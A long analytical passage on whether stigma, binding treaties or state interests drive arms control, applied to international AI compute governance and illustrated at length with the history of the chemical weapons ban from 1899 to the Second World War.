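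Inspectors also get credit for some discoveries that other people made. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites the uncovering of Iran's secret enrichment plants as a success for the IAEA. According to Wasil and colleagues, an Iranian opposition group exposed the programme in 2002 and the inspectors confirmed it. Defectors likewise revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Miller expects people to inform on work they find monstrous, and these cases show how much informers can matter. But moral disgust need not have been the motive, since the Iranian group wanted to bring down the government.

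Wasil and colleagues ask the same four questions about each agreement: what its purpose is, what powers its institutions have, how members govern it, and what happened when someone broke the rules. They don't ask why governments wanted the agreement or whether voters had demanded it. Their study can therefore provide evidence that inspection powers matter, but only limited evidence about norms and none about the effect of public opinion.

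Baker also describes a case in which verification operates without a binding treaty in force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force because it lacks some of the ratifications it requires, but its monitoring network operates anyway and detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. States that signed the treaty are generally thought to have kept to it. Since the treaty isn't in force, it can't explain their restraint as a binding agreement. They may expect detection, testing may have become disreputable, or they may have little need to test.

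### Whether institutions outlast moods

Another argument for formal rules is that public concern comes and goes. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, describes how quickly the official mood on AI changed. Governments met at Bletchley Park in 2023 to discuss AI safety, and several set up safety institutes. Two years later, the British and American institutes had new names, and the 2025 summit in the series had replaced "safety" with "action" in its title. Many attendees thought it resembled a trade show. A treaty might have slowed this change, since governments have to withdraw from one openly.

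States do withdraw from binding agreements, though. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty once missile defence began to look workable. It left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, and the IAEA at first continued to report that Iran was complying. After the Cold War, Western governments replaced their strict export controls with the looser Wassenaar Arrangement. Institutions also weaken as public concern fades, although more slowly than the concern itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that controls may need more upkeep as the danger seems to shrink.

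Institutions can also change what states will accept. The IAEA began by inspecting research reactors. Its remit grew during the 1960s to cover all the nuclear facilities a state had declared, and after Iraq to cover undeclared ones too. Baker quotes an IAEA history saying that governments would once have regarded unannounced inspections as "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty". Similarly, the Americans and Soviets allowed inspectors at intermediate-range missile sites before allowing them near long-range missiles.

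This is good evidence that norms can follow rules. After years under a weaker system, states came to expect one another to admit inspectors. But that norm concerns inspection, and the history doesn't show that inspection led people to think nuclear weapons were wrong.

### A treaty text waiting for political will

The draft that goes furthest on AI comes from MIRI, Nate Soares's institute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

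The draft regulates AI training by the amount of arithmetic it takes, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). It sets these limits:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a new AI system. DeepSeek-R1, an existing Chinese model, took about four times that much.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval and must accept monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

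The text relies on verification because, as Scher and colleagues say, the parties don't trust one another. Advanced chips come from few suppliers, and training a leading model takes thousands of them, so inspectors can count the chips.

The draft also bans some research, since better algorithms would let developers do more with fewer chips. This ban is much harder to inspect than the chip limits, because a researcher can work out an improvement on a whiteboard. Parties would use several methods to enforce it, but it probably depends more than the chip limits do on scientists who are willing to forgo the research and to report colleagues who don't. Stigma could therefore help most with the research ban, where verification is weakest.

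Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and they want the text ready for when it does. They expect other countries to join once they understand the risks better, which depends on beliefs about danger rather than moral condemnation of AI developers. They also cite a statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientific agreement that it is safe. The statement makes public support a condition for lifting the ban but does not specify how much support governments would need to impose one.

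Other law-first proposals handle political will in the same way. Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, design a "Compute Pause Button" that would cut off the computing power for dangerous training runs. They argue that rules must be binding because the incentives to defect from voluntary ones are too strong, but they see a role for voluntary schemes in building agreement before formal treaties. They don't assume that governments are ready to act. Baker recommends an incomplete verification system that governments could quickly extend "if and when the political will arises", and says he has studied only one of the factors that decide whether an AI treaty is possible.

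A good reason to develop verification before governments want a treaty is that the technology may take longer to build than their willingness lasts. Engineers have spent more than two decades building the sensor network for the nuclear test ban. If a disaster made governments willing to sign an AI treaty, but only for two years, and chips that can prove how their owners use them took five years to develop, starting work after the disaster would leave governments to choose between an unverifiable treaty and none. "Verification first" is then sensible advice about the order of preparation, and it is compatible with Miller's view that stigma has to create the political opening for a treaty.

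Chesterman thinks that major changes in global institutions require a crisis. The First World War led to the League of Nations and the Second to the United Nations, and he traces the IAEA to Hiroshima. The IAEA fits this pattern less neatly, because governments founded it in 1957, twelve years after the bombing. In the meantime, the United States had proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. The plan failed even though it was detailed and followed a recent catastrophe. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that scholars attribute the failure to Cold War tension, fears about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics, among other things. One study she reviews adds that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. If so, a prepared text and public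 alarm are not enough when a rival thinks the terms are unfair.

### What 43 works on the nuclear precedent say about norms

Hatz's review offers a partial test of Miller's complaint that AI governance scholars mostly ignore stigma. She collected works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI governance. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for articles and reports in English, then followed up the reference lists of the works she selected. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She ended up with 43 works and sorted them by the problem they address:

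- the early development and control of a transformative technology
- international security and strategy
- international institutions and agreements
- safety regulation within a country

Norms are not one of Hatz's categories. They come up most directly under institutions and agreements, where she calls verification a dominant theme. Software is easy to hide and changes quickly, so some scholars conclude that inspectors could not check limits on it. Where verification looks intractable, they turn to norms, measures that build confidence between rivals, and communities of experts. Hatz cites a 2016 work by Edward Geist, a 2019 work by Matthijs Maas, and a 2024 chapter published by the research organisation RAND for this point. Her collection also includes NPT+, with its norms of use.

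Informal restraint appears in other parts of the review under different names. Katja Grace studied Szilárd's campaign to persuade physicists to keep fission research secret, an attempt to create a norm. Grace finds that it had limited or ambiguous success, though it probably made physicists more aware of what their work could lead to. Another work looks at prestige, which states seek partly because they care what others think of them. Counting only passages that use the word "norm" would therefore understate how much of this literature deals with social pressure.

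The review is a limited test of Miller's complaint because a search that names institutions will tend to find papers about institutions. Hatz's examples of her search terms include "arms control", "IAEA", "CERN" and "nonproliferation", always combined with "artificial intelligence". None of the examples is "norm", "taboo" or "public opinion", though she may not have listed every term, and a study of the nuclear taboo might well mention arms control and turn up anyway.

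Her review also leaves out, by design, scholarship that compares AI only with land mines, chemical weapons or human cloning, the cases in which stigma is most likely to feature. She excluded works that argue for extending existing international law to AI-enabled weapons too, which removes part of the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and scholars have paid a lot of attention to norms. The review is sound evidence that scholars who take lessons from nuclear history concentrate on institutions and verification, but it can't show that AI governance scholars as a whole ignore norms.

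### How far the charge of neglect holds

AI governance scholars give norms at least some attention. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine professional norms at length before judging them too weak. Gary Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez have studied soft law for AI, including companies' voluntary principles. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe were surveying Americans about AI and its governance as early as 2018. Norms are hard to avoid when writing about global AI governance because, as Chesterman observes, nearly everything governments have agreed so far is non-binding.

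Critics might instead object that scholars treat norms as second-best to law, which is largely true of those who put verification first. Al Ramiah and colleagues see voluntary commitments as a stage on the way to binding ones. The works Hatz cites turn to norms where inspection looks impossible, and even NPT+ relies on norms among the leading states partly to avoid inspecting them. These writers rank norms lower because, they argue, the gain from breaking an AI agreement could outweigh any harm from disapproval. Critics of the ranking need to answer that argument.

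Others are more positive about starting without binding rules. Chesterman points to human rights, where governments in the twentieth century deliberately began with undemanding commitments that many states would accept. On this view, a weak declaration with wide support can help bring about stronger law later.

Another criticism is that scholars study norms without asking how they lead to treaties. Surveys of individuals' views and catalogues of organisations' voluntary principles don't explain why a government would later accept a binding text. Maas is the clearest exception. His 2019 article used nuclear history to argue that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions adopt them, and that organised groups of experts can start arms control. His 2025 book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, returns to the idea. As Chesterman describes it, communities of experts first establish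 a norm about a new technology, and governments later build cooperation and institutions on it.

In this process, norms lead to agreements through the work of specialists. Chesterman objects that it lets small, informal, like-minded groups settle the norms, and that it may take too long. The general public plays little part in it. Wasil and colleagues leave public demand out of their questions, Baker puts other political factors outside his study, and Hatz reports no lesson about public opinion from her 43 works. The evidence therefore supports a narrower charge than Miller's. AI governance scholars do study norms, and some study how norms lead to agreements, but those who draw on past arms control have said little about whether mass moral condemnation can produce a treaty.

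Private companies make this gap more important. Chesterman argues that a few firms decide what frontier AI to build, how fast, and when to release it. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, UN members made human rights commitments of their own but only called on technology companies to respect human rights. A norm among diplomats may never influence the people who build the systems, whereas Miller wants stigma to affect those people directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead see the companies' role as making restraint easier, because companies must obey the law in a way that states need not, so a government that decides to restrain its AI companies has the means to do it. They add that states may try to catch up once they notice how far ahead the companies are, and a government that builds frontier AI for its own security would be much harder to restrain through law or stigma.

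## The view that states' interests decide and norms follow

Realists think states act mainly in pursuit of security and power. They doubt that stigma or law would stop a government from building a weapon it thinks it needs. In their account, states give up weapons they can do without and later describe that restraint as a norm.

### Weapons that nobody needed

In *Aerial Bombardment* (1928), a study of attempts to limit bombing from the air, M. W. Royse claimed that "a weapon will be restricted in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness".

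Royse's main evidence came from the peace conferences at The Hague in 1899 and 1907. In 1899 most of the governments present renounced expanding bullets, shells that spread asphyxiating gas, and explosives dropped from balloons. Royse argued that they gave up nothing of military value. Nobody had yet used a gas shell, balloons were almost worthless for bombing, and expanding bullets were too inaccurate for the distances at which European armies by then fought. The conferences did not ban high-explosive shells or torpedoes, which armies and navies relied on.

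Governments also tended to find a weapon immoral when it favoured their rivals. In 1856 Britain and France, which had large navies, called it barbarous to license private ships to attack enemy merchants. The United States had a small navy and refused to give up the practice without compensation. In his introduction to Royse's book, the American naval officer J. O. Fisher gives a similar account of submarines. Britain paid Robert Fulton to develop one in 1804, but lost interest after its victory at Trafalgar left it in command of the sea. After German submarines threatened that command in the First World War, Britain wanted to outlaw them.

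The 1899 conference is also an early test of public opinion. The Russian Tsar had called it to reduce armaments, and the press took up the idea with enthusiasm. The chief American delegate described books and letters pouring in from all classes of society. Royse thought the public might have obtained at least a temporary limit on arms if it had been in charge. The 26 governments agreed only to study the question, and the 1907 conference repeated that resolution. However, people were hoping for peace in general, so the case is weaker evidence about what they could have achieved by condemning one particular weapon.

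Royse expected states to bomb cities whatever the rules, and in the Second World War they did. But his claim about ineffective weapons is hard to test if "ineffective" just means whatever armies have stopped using. Expanding bullets, for example, had uses. A British general at The Hague wanted to keep them for colonial wars, and CNAS notes that police forces regularly use them today. Royse also allowed for what he called social sanction, meaning the minimum standards of a civilisation. He thought it ruled out killing prisoners and might delay the use of an indiscriminate weapon if the weapon shocked neutral countries.

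### Treaties that ask little

Many treaties have good compliance records, but this may not count against the realists, because states tend to make treaties they can easily keep. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) make this argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were answering scholars who had found that states usually keep their agreements with little enforcement, and who attributed most breaches to unclear rules, weak administration or changed circumstances.

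They illustrate this with a school board member who has cut orchestra rehearsals by three-quarters. She attends 15 concerts in her own district and 15 in a district that made no cuts, and hears equally few mistakes in both. She concludes that rehearsals don't matter, but her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

A treaty's depth of cooperation is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A state that would otherwise build 100 missiles gives up only two by complying fully with a limit of 98. If the limit is 40 and the state builds 50, it violates the treaty but gives up 50 missiles.

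Deeper treaties are also harder to enforce. Downs and colleagues model two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. Threatening two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut in tariffs, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the reasoning also applies to arms treaties, because the more a treaty restricts a state, the more the state can gain by cheating.

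This argument weakens claims about treaties more than claims about norms. Measuring a treaty's depth requires estimating what states would have done without it, and a norm may be the reason they would have held back anyway. If public disgust had already made a government unwilling to use a weapon, a later ban would change almost nothing, but disgust would still have caused the restraint. A good compliance record is therefore consistent with both realism and Geoffrey Miller's view that stigma comes first.

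### Inspection as a threat

Realists also have to explain why states don't limit useful weapons more often. An arms race costs both sides money, and they could in principle agree on the same balance of power for less. Fear of cheating is only part of the answer, since a government can admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle is the other information inspectors might gain, because access that reassures a rival may also show it where to attack.

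In their model, a deal therefore requires monitoring that makes detection likely enough to deter cheating, without revealing so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If deterrence requires a 60 per cent chance of detection, but a government can safely allow only enough access for 40 per cent, no deal is possible. A monitoring device that reveals less about other secrets might raise the safe level to 70 per cent, and then a deal could work.

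Coe and Vaynman apply the model to three periods:

- **Iraq after 1991.** Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. They wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that protected him, while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.
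- **The years between the world wars.** The great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count. They did not limit armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed these partly because they would have revealed how weak its forces were.
- **The Cold War.** In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. Later negotiators settled on more limited access, including a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles.

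The model also assumes that states follow their interests, but it contradicts Royse's rule, because it implies that states could agree to limit even a decisive weapon if monitoring revealed only whether they were complying. The INF case is less clear-cut as evidence for the model than it first appears, because inspections improved between the two rounds of talks, but Mikhail Gorbachev also came to power. Public opinion has no independent role in the model. A campaign might push governments to look for a safer way to inspect, but it could not make it safe for them to reveal their secrets.

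*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs. Data centres are visible, but monitoring them could also reveal which ones do military work and how quickly a country can mobilise its chips. The more equipment civilian and military uses share, the harder it is to keep such secrets from inspectors. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines this problem for technologies in general. As Daley explains, it contrasts missile silos, which are easy to recognise, with fermenters that can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

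Better technology doesn't necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that small satellites and AI can improve both monitoring and espionage. Daley adds that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." Even if inspectors could keep every secret, he argues, a government that expects its lead in AI to give it a lasting monopoly has no reason to accept monitoring.

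### Where public revulsion enters

The CNAS study, by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, sorts the conditions for successful arms control into desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how a weapon's horribleness, including any threat to stability, compares with its military value. Feasibility covers the practical conditions. Revulsion could affect some of these conditions much more than others.

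| Condition | What it requires | Possible effect of public revulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Desirability | States want their rivals to lack the weapon more than they want to keep it | Strong, if governments share the revulsion or fear voters who do |
| Clarity | A simple line, such as "no gas" | Some, because people can rally behind a total ban |
| Ability to comply | Rules that armies can follow in combat | Little |
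| Verification | A way to see whether others comply | Indirect, by encouraging people to inform |
| Number of states | Agreement among all those whose restraint is essential | Strong only if it reaches those countries |

CNAS also cites the legal scholar Sean Watts, who lists notoriety among six factors that affect whether a weapon can be regulated. Campaigns and public disapproval can increase a weapon's notoriety, but Watts, like Rebecca Crootof, considers effectiveness the most important factor. Revulsion can also affect how diplomats write a treaty. According to CNAS, the drafters of the bans on land mines and cluster munitions seem to have understood that a total prohibition helps to stigmatise a weapon. They made both bans total and put the exceptions into the definitions.

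Military AI does poorly on several of these conditions. CNAS compares banning all military AI to pledging in the late nineteenth century not to use industrial technology in war. A government could also replace permitted software with banned software as soon as inspectors left. Talk of AI as a "game-changing" technology makes matters worse by raising the technology's apparent value. The study therefore recommends limits on specific uses.

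### What states take their interests to be

Jeffrey Legro's *Which Norms Matter?* (1997) challenges the realist assumption that governments know what serves their interests in war. It found that their view of those interests often depends on the habits of their armed forces. Legro compared how states in the Second World War approached submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and the use of gas. Organisational culture, meaning what each service believed about the right way to fight, explained their restraint better than either the strength of the international norm or material advantage. Germany's navy valued submarines as a weapon against trade and soon dropped the legal limits on them. The British navy saw submarines mainly as support for its battle fleet and kept to the limits for longer.

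Legro's account can complicate even a case that seems to be explained by fear of retaliation. CNAS says Hitler at first refrained from bombing British cities because he feared that Britain would respond in kind. Legro emphasises that the German air force had prepared mainly to support armies, while the British had built theirs around strategic bombing. Both the fear and the preparation may have mattered. If Legro is right, public opinion has the best chance of restricting a weapon before a service builds its plans and training around it. CNAS likewise says a new technology can be easier to ban because no part of the armed forces depends on it yet.

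Legro's theory explains conduct in war better than it explains why governments sign treaties. Constructivists, who study how shared ideas shape politics, object to realism more broadly, arguing that norms influence what states regard as their interests. An army could still profit from selling its prisoners, for instance, but hardly any government today would consider it an option. Royse comes close to this view when he writes that ideas of military effectiveness are mostly products of the culture of the time.

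The constructivist argument can also become impossible to test, because one can attribute any interest to some earlier norm. To support it, a researcher has to show that the norm changed first and that officials then judged the same weapon differently, even though its military value had stayed the same.

States have sometimes given up weapons they considered useful, such as the INF missiles. CNAS adds that the United States and the Soviet Union refrained from pursuing anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without any formal agreement. These cases count against Royse's rule but not against realism as a whole, since a state may gain more from its rival's restraint than it loses from its own.

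Motives can also be mixed. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that supporters of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences pursued disarmament, stability and national advantage at the same time. A government can therefore sign a treaty partly for moral reasons even when it expects to benefit.

### Telling the explanations apart

Realists explain each of the main precedents by states' interests. They attribute the non-use of gas on Second World War battlefields to fear of retaliation, the ban on biological weapons to the weapons' low military value, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the superpowers' mutual vulnerability and their wish to keep other states out. The evidence should differ depending on which view is correct.

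| If this view is right | Timing | Who signs | Behaviour under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stigma must come first | Widespread condemnation precedes serious negotiations | States whose publics condemn the weapon, including some that rely on it | States hold back even when the weapon would help and nobody could retaliate |
| Binding rules and verification come first | Compliance improves once inspections start, and condemnation may come later | States that can check on their rivals | States hold back while they expect detection and penalties |
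| Interests decide | Agreement follows a fall in the weapon's value, or a safer way to monitor it | States that lack the weapon, or gain more from others' restraint than they lose | States break the rules when the weapon becomes valuable enough and retaliation unlikely |

Legro's view implies that two states facing the same norm and the same threat should behave differently if their armed forces have different habits.

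Timing is the weakest of these tests, since condemnation can come before a ban without causing it. The list of signatories is more informative if one knows how much each state wanted the weapon. The best evidence comes from weapons that become more useful after they are banned. Royse describes such a case, the 1899 ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Once aircraft made bombing practical, Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify the 1907 renewal, which applied only to wars in which every participant had accepted it. This fits the realist prediction, but Royse doubted that any international norm against bombing existed even in 1928. The balloon ban therefore shows how a treaty can fail when little stigma supports it. A fair test of stigma needs a weapon that people already abhorred when it became useful.

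## Chemical weapons: banned on paper, used, then stigmatised

Poison gas comes close to being such a weapon. Many societies condemned poison long before armies could fire it in shells. Governments also banned gas shells sixteen years before trench warfare made gas attractive, so the case tests the effect of law as well as stigma.

### A ban on shells that nobody had made

The Manusmrti, a founding text of Hindu law more than 2,000 years old, contains the earliest recorded ban on poison in war, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons*. Other cultures adopted similar codes. None of these codes bound the enemy, and the Islamic and Christian rules applied only among fellow believers.

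*The development of the norm against the use of poison* (Moon, 2008) argues that the norm against chemical weapons builds on the older taboo against poison. Military manuals treated poisoning as the conduct of criminals rather than soldiers, since a poisoner kills by treachery and out of sight. *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (Price, 1995) cites a study that traces the legal rule mainly to the self-interest of medieval monarchs, whose rivals often poisoned their food or drink. By the end of the nineteenth century, nobody felt a need to defend the rule, and governments meeting at The Hague in 1899 banned poison and poisoned weapons with hardly any discussion.

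They dealt with gas in a separate declaration, promising not to use projectiles designed to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Mattox (2020), in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, points out that the promise applied only in wars between parties to the declaration and lapsed if a non-party state joined the fighting. Bunn, in *Banning Poison Gas and Germ Warfare*, counts twenty-seven parties, including every participant in the conference except the United States. Mattox lists Japan as an exception too.

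The American delegate, the naval officer Alfred Mahan, refused because nobody had yet fully developed such shells, which other governments saw as a reason to agree. In Bunk's *The International Chemical Weapons Taboo*, an essay for general readers, Price agrees with Royse that those governments were giving up nothing important. But there was already some social pressure, as a member of the American commission reported that others were inclined to "attach odium" to its position. Price takes this as a sign that a norm was tentatively emerging. The norm was among diplomats, and the public had little to do with it.

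Price uses genealogy, a method that comes from the philosophers Friedrich Nietzsche and Michel Foucault. It traces how people came to see a practice as wrong, without assuming that today's reasons for the rule explain how it began. In Price's account, the 1899 declaration was largely an accident of timing, but it gave later opponents of gas a law to cite.

An early ban can't fully explain the stigma against chemical weapons, since the same conference also banned bombing from balloons, and that ban failed. People had long been disgusted by poison but had no similar feeling about bombs, which may be why chemical weapons became stigmatised while the balloon ban was forgotten.

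### Ypres

By early 1915 the armies on the Western Front had dug in, and neither side could break through. Erich von Falkenhayn, the German commander, later explained that ordinary weapons often failed completely against trenches. Gas seemed likely to work better, and it put little strain on German industry. On 22 April, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops released chlorine towards the Allied lines. *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, a brief from the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), puts the amount at about 160 tonnes.

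Germany argued that it had not broken the declaration, because the chlorine came from cylinders, not projectiles. Soon both sides were firing gas shells, which the declaration plainly covered, and each said the other had broken the rules first.

The British general Charles Ferguson called gas "a cowardly form of warfare". He also wrote that Britain could not win unless it killed or disabled more men than it lost, and that it must copy the enemy's weapons if this required it. Ferguson clearly held the norm against gas, but he set it aside once the weapon seemed useful and the enemy had it.

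The declaration held a little longer in some cases. Price reports that the French and British at first banned shells filled with phosgene or prussic acid, which are more poisonous than chlorine. The French allowed phosgene only at the end of February 1916, when they were in danger of losing Verdun, and first fired prussic acid on the Somme that July. The director of the French chemical services claimed in 1919 that France had held these shells back until Germany used something comparable. Price urges caution about postwar accounts like this one, but if it is true, the declaration delayed the use of these shells by a few months.

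Gas injured about 1.29 million people in the war, according to Mattox. Some 93 per cent survived, so it killed roughly 90,000. Its defenders called it the most humane weapon of the war, but soldiers who had experienced it disagreed. Mattox observes that gas enraged men who had learned to shrug off shellfire. Ernest Shepard, a British sergeant major gassed in the fighting around Ypres, called the attack "the most barbarous act known in modern warfare". He wrote that his men had died "like rats in a trap" and that his regiment would take no more prisoners.

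Sawers, who draws on Price's work, concludes that norms set in advance did little to restrain the use of gas and that the stigma against it was built afterwards. The record of 1915 supports the first claim. The second needs some qualification, because the old rule against poison already gave people a way to describe what they had seen. But in 1915 they had no shared expectation that a state at war would go without gas while its enemy used it.

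### "The general opinion of the civilized world"

After the war, the Allies were more eager to take gas away from Germany than to give it up themselves. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles banned German gas weapons. That same year Winston Churchill, then a British minister, wrote that Britain was arguing at the peace conference for keeping gas "as a permanent method of warfare". He did not understand the "squeamishness" about it.

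Some of the public's fear of gas came from people who wanted to keep it as a weapon. In March 1921 the *New York Times* reported that three drops of a new poison would kill anyone they touched. The story relied on reports circulated by the US Chemical Warfare Service, the army branch responsible for gas, which had an obvious interest in making gas seem important. Price finds several such alarmist claims in these years. They helped convince people that gas was fundamentally different from other weapons, though high explosive had killed far more soldiers.

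Governments first put this feeling in writing at Washington. On 6 February 1922 the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan signed a treaty on submarines and gas. It declared gas "justly condemned by the general opinion of the civilized world" and banned its use. The United States promoted the ban even though, according to an official American assessment that Price quotes, abolishing gas warfare would deprive the country of a "material advantage". The US Senate approved the treaty without a dissenting vote, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The treaty never entered into force, because all five states had to ratify it and France objected to the rules on submarines.

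The next attempt came about almost by chance. The Trench's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015), by the chemical weapons scholar Jean Pascal Zanders, reconstructs the talks from the conference records. In May 1925 governments met in Geneva to regulate the arms trade, with only conventional weapons on the agenda. On the second day, US senator Theodore Burton proposed a ban on exporting poison gas for war. Poland asked to include bacteriological weapons, and the delegates welcomed both ideas.

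A technical committee then asked chemists and physiologists how to tell a chemical weapon from an ordinary chemical, and learned that nobody could. Factories used all the necessary materials every day, and farmers now used some chemicals that industry had first made only for the war. A Columbia University professor warned that a chemical plant could switch to making weapons "almost overnight".

An export ban would also have been unfair, as Turkey, Greece and Brazil pointed out. Countries with a chemical industry could still arm themselves, while countries without one could not buy gas or retaliate with it. The British delegate added that banning gas exports would not prevent anyone from using gas. By June the conference had concluded that an export ban was unworkable unless states first agreed never to use the weapon.

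The delegates had no instructions to negotiate a ban on use, so they considered leaving it to a special conference. They changed their minds because, as Zanders puts it, they felt that "world opinion expected a firm statement". France suggested a short protocol, and the delegates signed it on 17 June 1925, six weeks after their conference opened. This Geneva Protocol reuses the Washington treaty's phrase about the opinion of the civilised world.

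That phrase is weak evidence by itself, since drafters had been copying it from one text to the next and no polls existed to support it. The delegates' change of mind is better evidence, because they stayed to write a protocol partly out of fear of how going home with nothing would look. Public opinion helped persuade them to produce something, but the chemistry and the quarrel over fairness limited them to a ban on use with no inspections or penalties.

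Some delegates also considered how the text would affect public opinion. Hungary proposed publishing every discovery about protection against gas, so that nobody would gain by using gas. A French colonel objected that regulating defence would mean conceding that chemical warfare might happen, and so weaken the "moral and effective scope" of the ban. Hungary withdrew the proposal.

### What the Protocol left alone

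The Protocol entered into force on 8 February 1928, and 146 states had joined by April 2025 (Zanders, 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). It allowed states to make and stockpile gas, and many reserved the right to use it. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the Protocol would no longer bind them if an enemy or an enemy's ally broke it (Virtual Biosecurity Center), so in effect they had promised only not to use gas first.

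Some countries used chemical weapons without waiting to be attacked. Britain used a new chemical device against Bolshevik forces in Russia in 1919. Spain used several agents against Berber rebels in Morocco between 1921 and 1927, and French aircraft dropped mustard gas near Fez in the same war. Spain and France were thus using gas in the years when diplomats in Washington and Geneva were declaring that civilised opinion condemned it.

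The word "civilised" helps to explain how people reconciled the two. In his 1919 memorandum, Churchill wrote that he was "strongly in favor of using poisoned gas against uncivilised tribes", though he preferred gases that did no lasting harm. Price argues that the taboo worked as a mark of civilised conduct, and that this let powerful states decide who deserved its protection. In 1936 Britain sent diplomats to investigate a mere suggestion that someone might use gas in the Spanish Civil War. Reports that Japan was using it against the Chinese drew no such response. After Italy gassed Ethiopian troops in the mid-1930s, the American military denied that there was anything to learn from the use of gas against an unprepared enemy in a colonial war.

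The Protocol didn't stop states from preparing for gas warfare either. Zanders finds that the share of independent states with an active offensive programme peaked on the eve of the Second World War. Several European governments helped smaller countries acquire chemical weapons because they worried more about one state having a monopoly than about the weapons spreading.

The clearest evidence that public disgust was not enough is the American failure to ratify the ban on gas agreed in 1925. The United States had proposed the talks, and its Senate had already approved the same ban once. But according to the online history exhibit *The Geneva Protocol*, advocates of chemical warfare began a concerted campaign against ratification. Veterans joined in, and the exhibit's page on *U.S. Ratification Failure* quotes the American Legion, the largest veterans' organisation, describing gas as "one of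 the most humane weapons of warfare".

Members of the Chemical Warfare Service, who had recently been frightening newspaper readers about gas, now said it was not so terrible. The president of the American Chemical Society blamed hysteria and propaganda for the widespread feeling against it, which Price finds ironic. His complaint shows that even the Protocol's opponents believed the public was against gas. The opponents still won, and the United States did not ratify the Protocol until 22 January 1975, nearly half a century after signing it.

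Neither the weapon nor public opinion changed much between 1922 and 1926, so neither easily explains the Senate's change. In 1922 gas was one clause in a larger treaty and attracted little organised resistance. By 1926 the people with something to lose had organised, and the broad dislike of gas that had been enough to overcome indifference could not overcome their lobbying.

Buergenthal's *Legal Aspects of the Geneva Protocol of 1925* records that President Richard Nixon revived the Protocol in November 1969 by announcing that he would ask the Senate to approve it. He also confirmed that the United States would not be the first to use lethal chemical weapons. By then American forces had used tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam, and the UN General Assembly had passed several resolutions calling for a stronger Protocol. The United States maintained that the Protocol did not cover tear gas,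 so the version it eventually accepted was less restrictive.

### Why armies held back in the Second World War

No European army used gas on a large scale against another in the Second World War, although all the main powers had it. This restraint is the most important episode in the history of the norm, and historians still disagree about its cause. Possible explanations include the norm itself, reinforced by the Protocol, and fear of retaliation. Another is that military men disliked gas, either because it was impractical or, as Legro argues, because it did not fit the way they were used to fighting.

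Fear of retaliation explains German restraint better than moral feeling among the country's leaders does. Britain could have dropped gas on German cities, and the same German government murdered people in extermination camps with hydrogen cyanide. But the reservations to the Protocol make these explanations hard to separate, because a state that sincerely promised not to use gas first would behave exactly like a state that only feared being gassed in return.

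Cases in which one side had less to fear are more helpful.

| Explanation | Britain and Germany | Japan against China | United States against Japan in 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | Fits, since both could retaliate | Fits, since China had little means to retaliate | Fits poorly, since Japan could do little to American cities |
| A norm against gas | Fits | Fits only if Japan thought the norm did not protect the Chinese | Fits |
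| Military dislike | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits, especially if American forces were not ready to use gas |

Japan attacked Chinese cities and positions with gas many times, which follows the colonial pattern of the 1920s and is strong evidence that fear of retaliation mattered. But the United States did not use gas against Japan, although it had not ratified the Protocol and had little reason to fear retaliation in kind. It held back even after President Franklin Roosevelt, who firmly opposed using gas, died in April 1945, and even though racist propaganda had made many Americans more willing to see it used on the Japanese. Price takes seriously a suggestion from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that armed forces had never fully accepted gas as a weapon of war, and that adopting it would have disturbed them as institutions.

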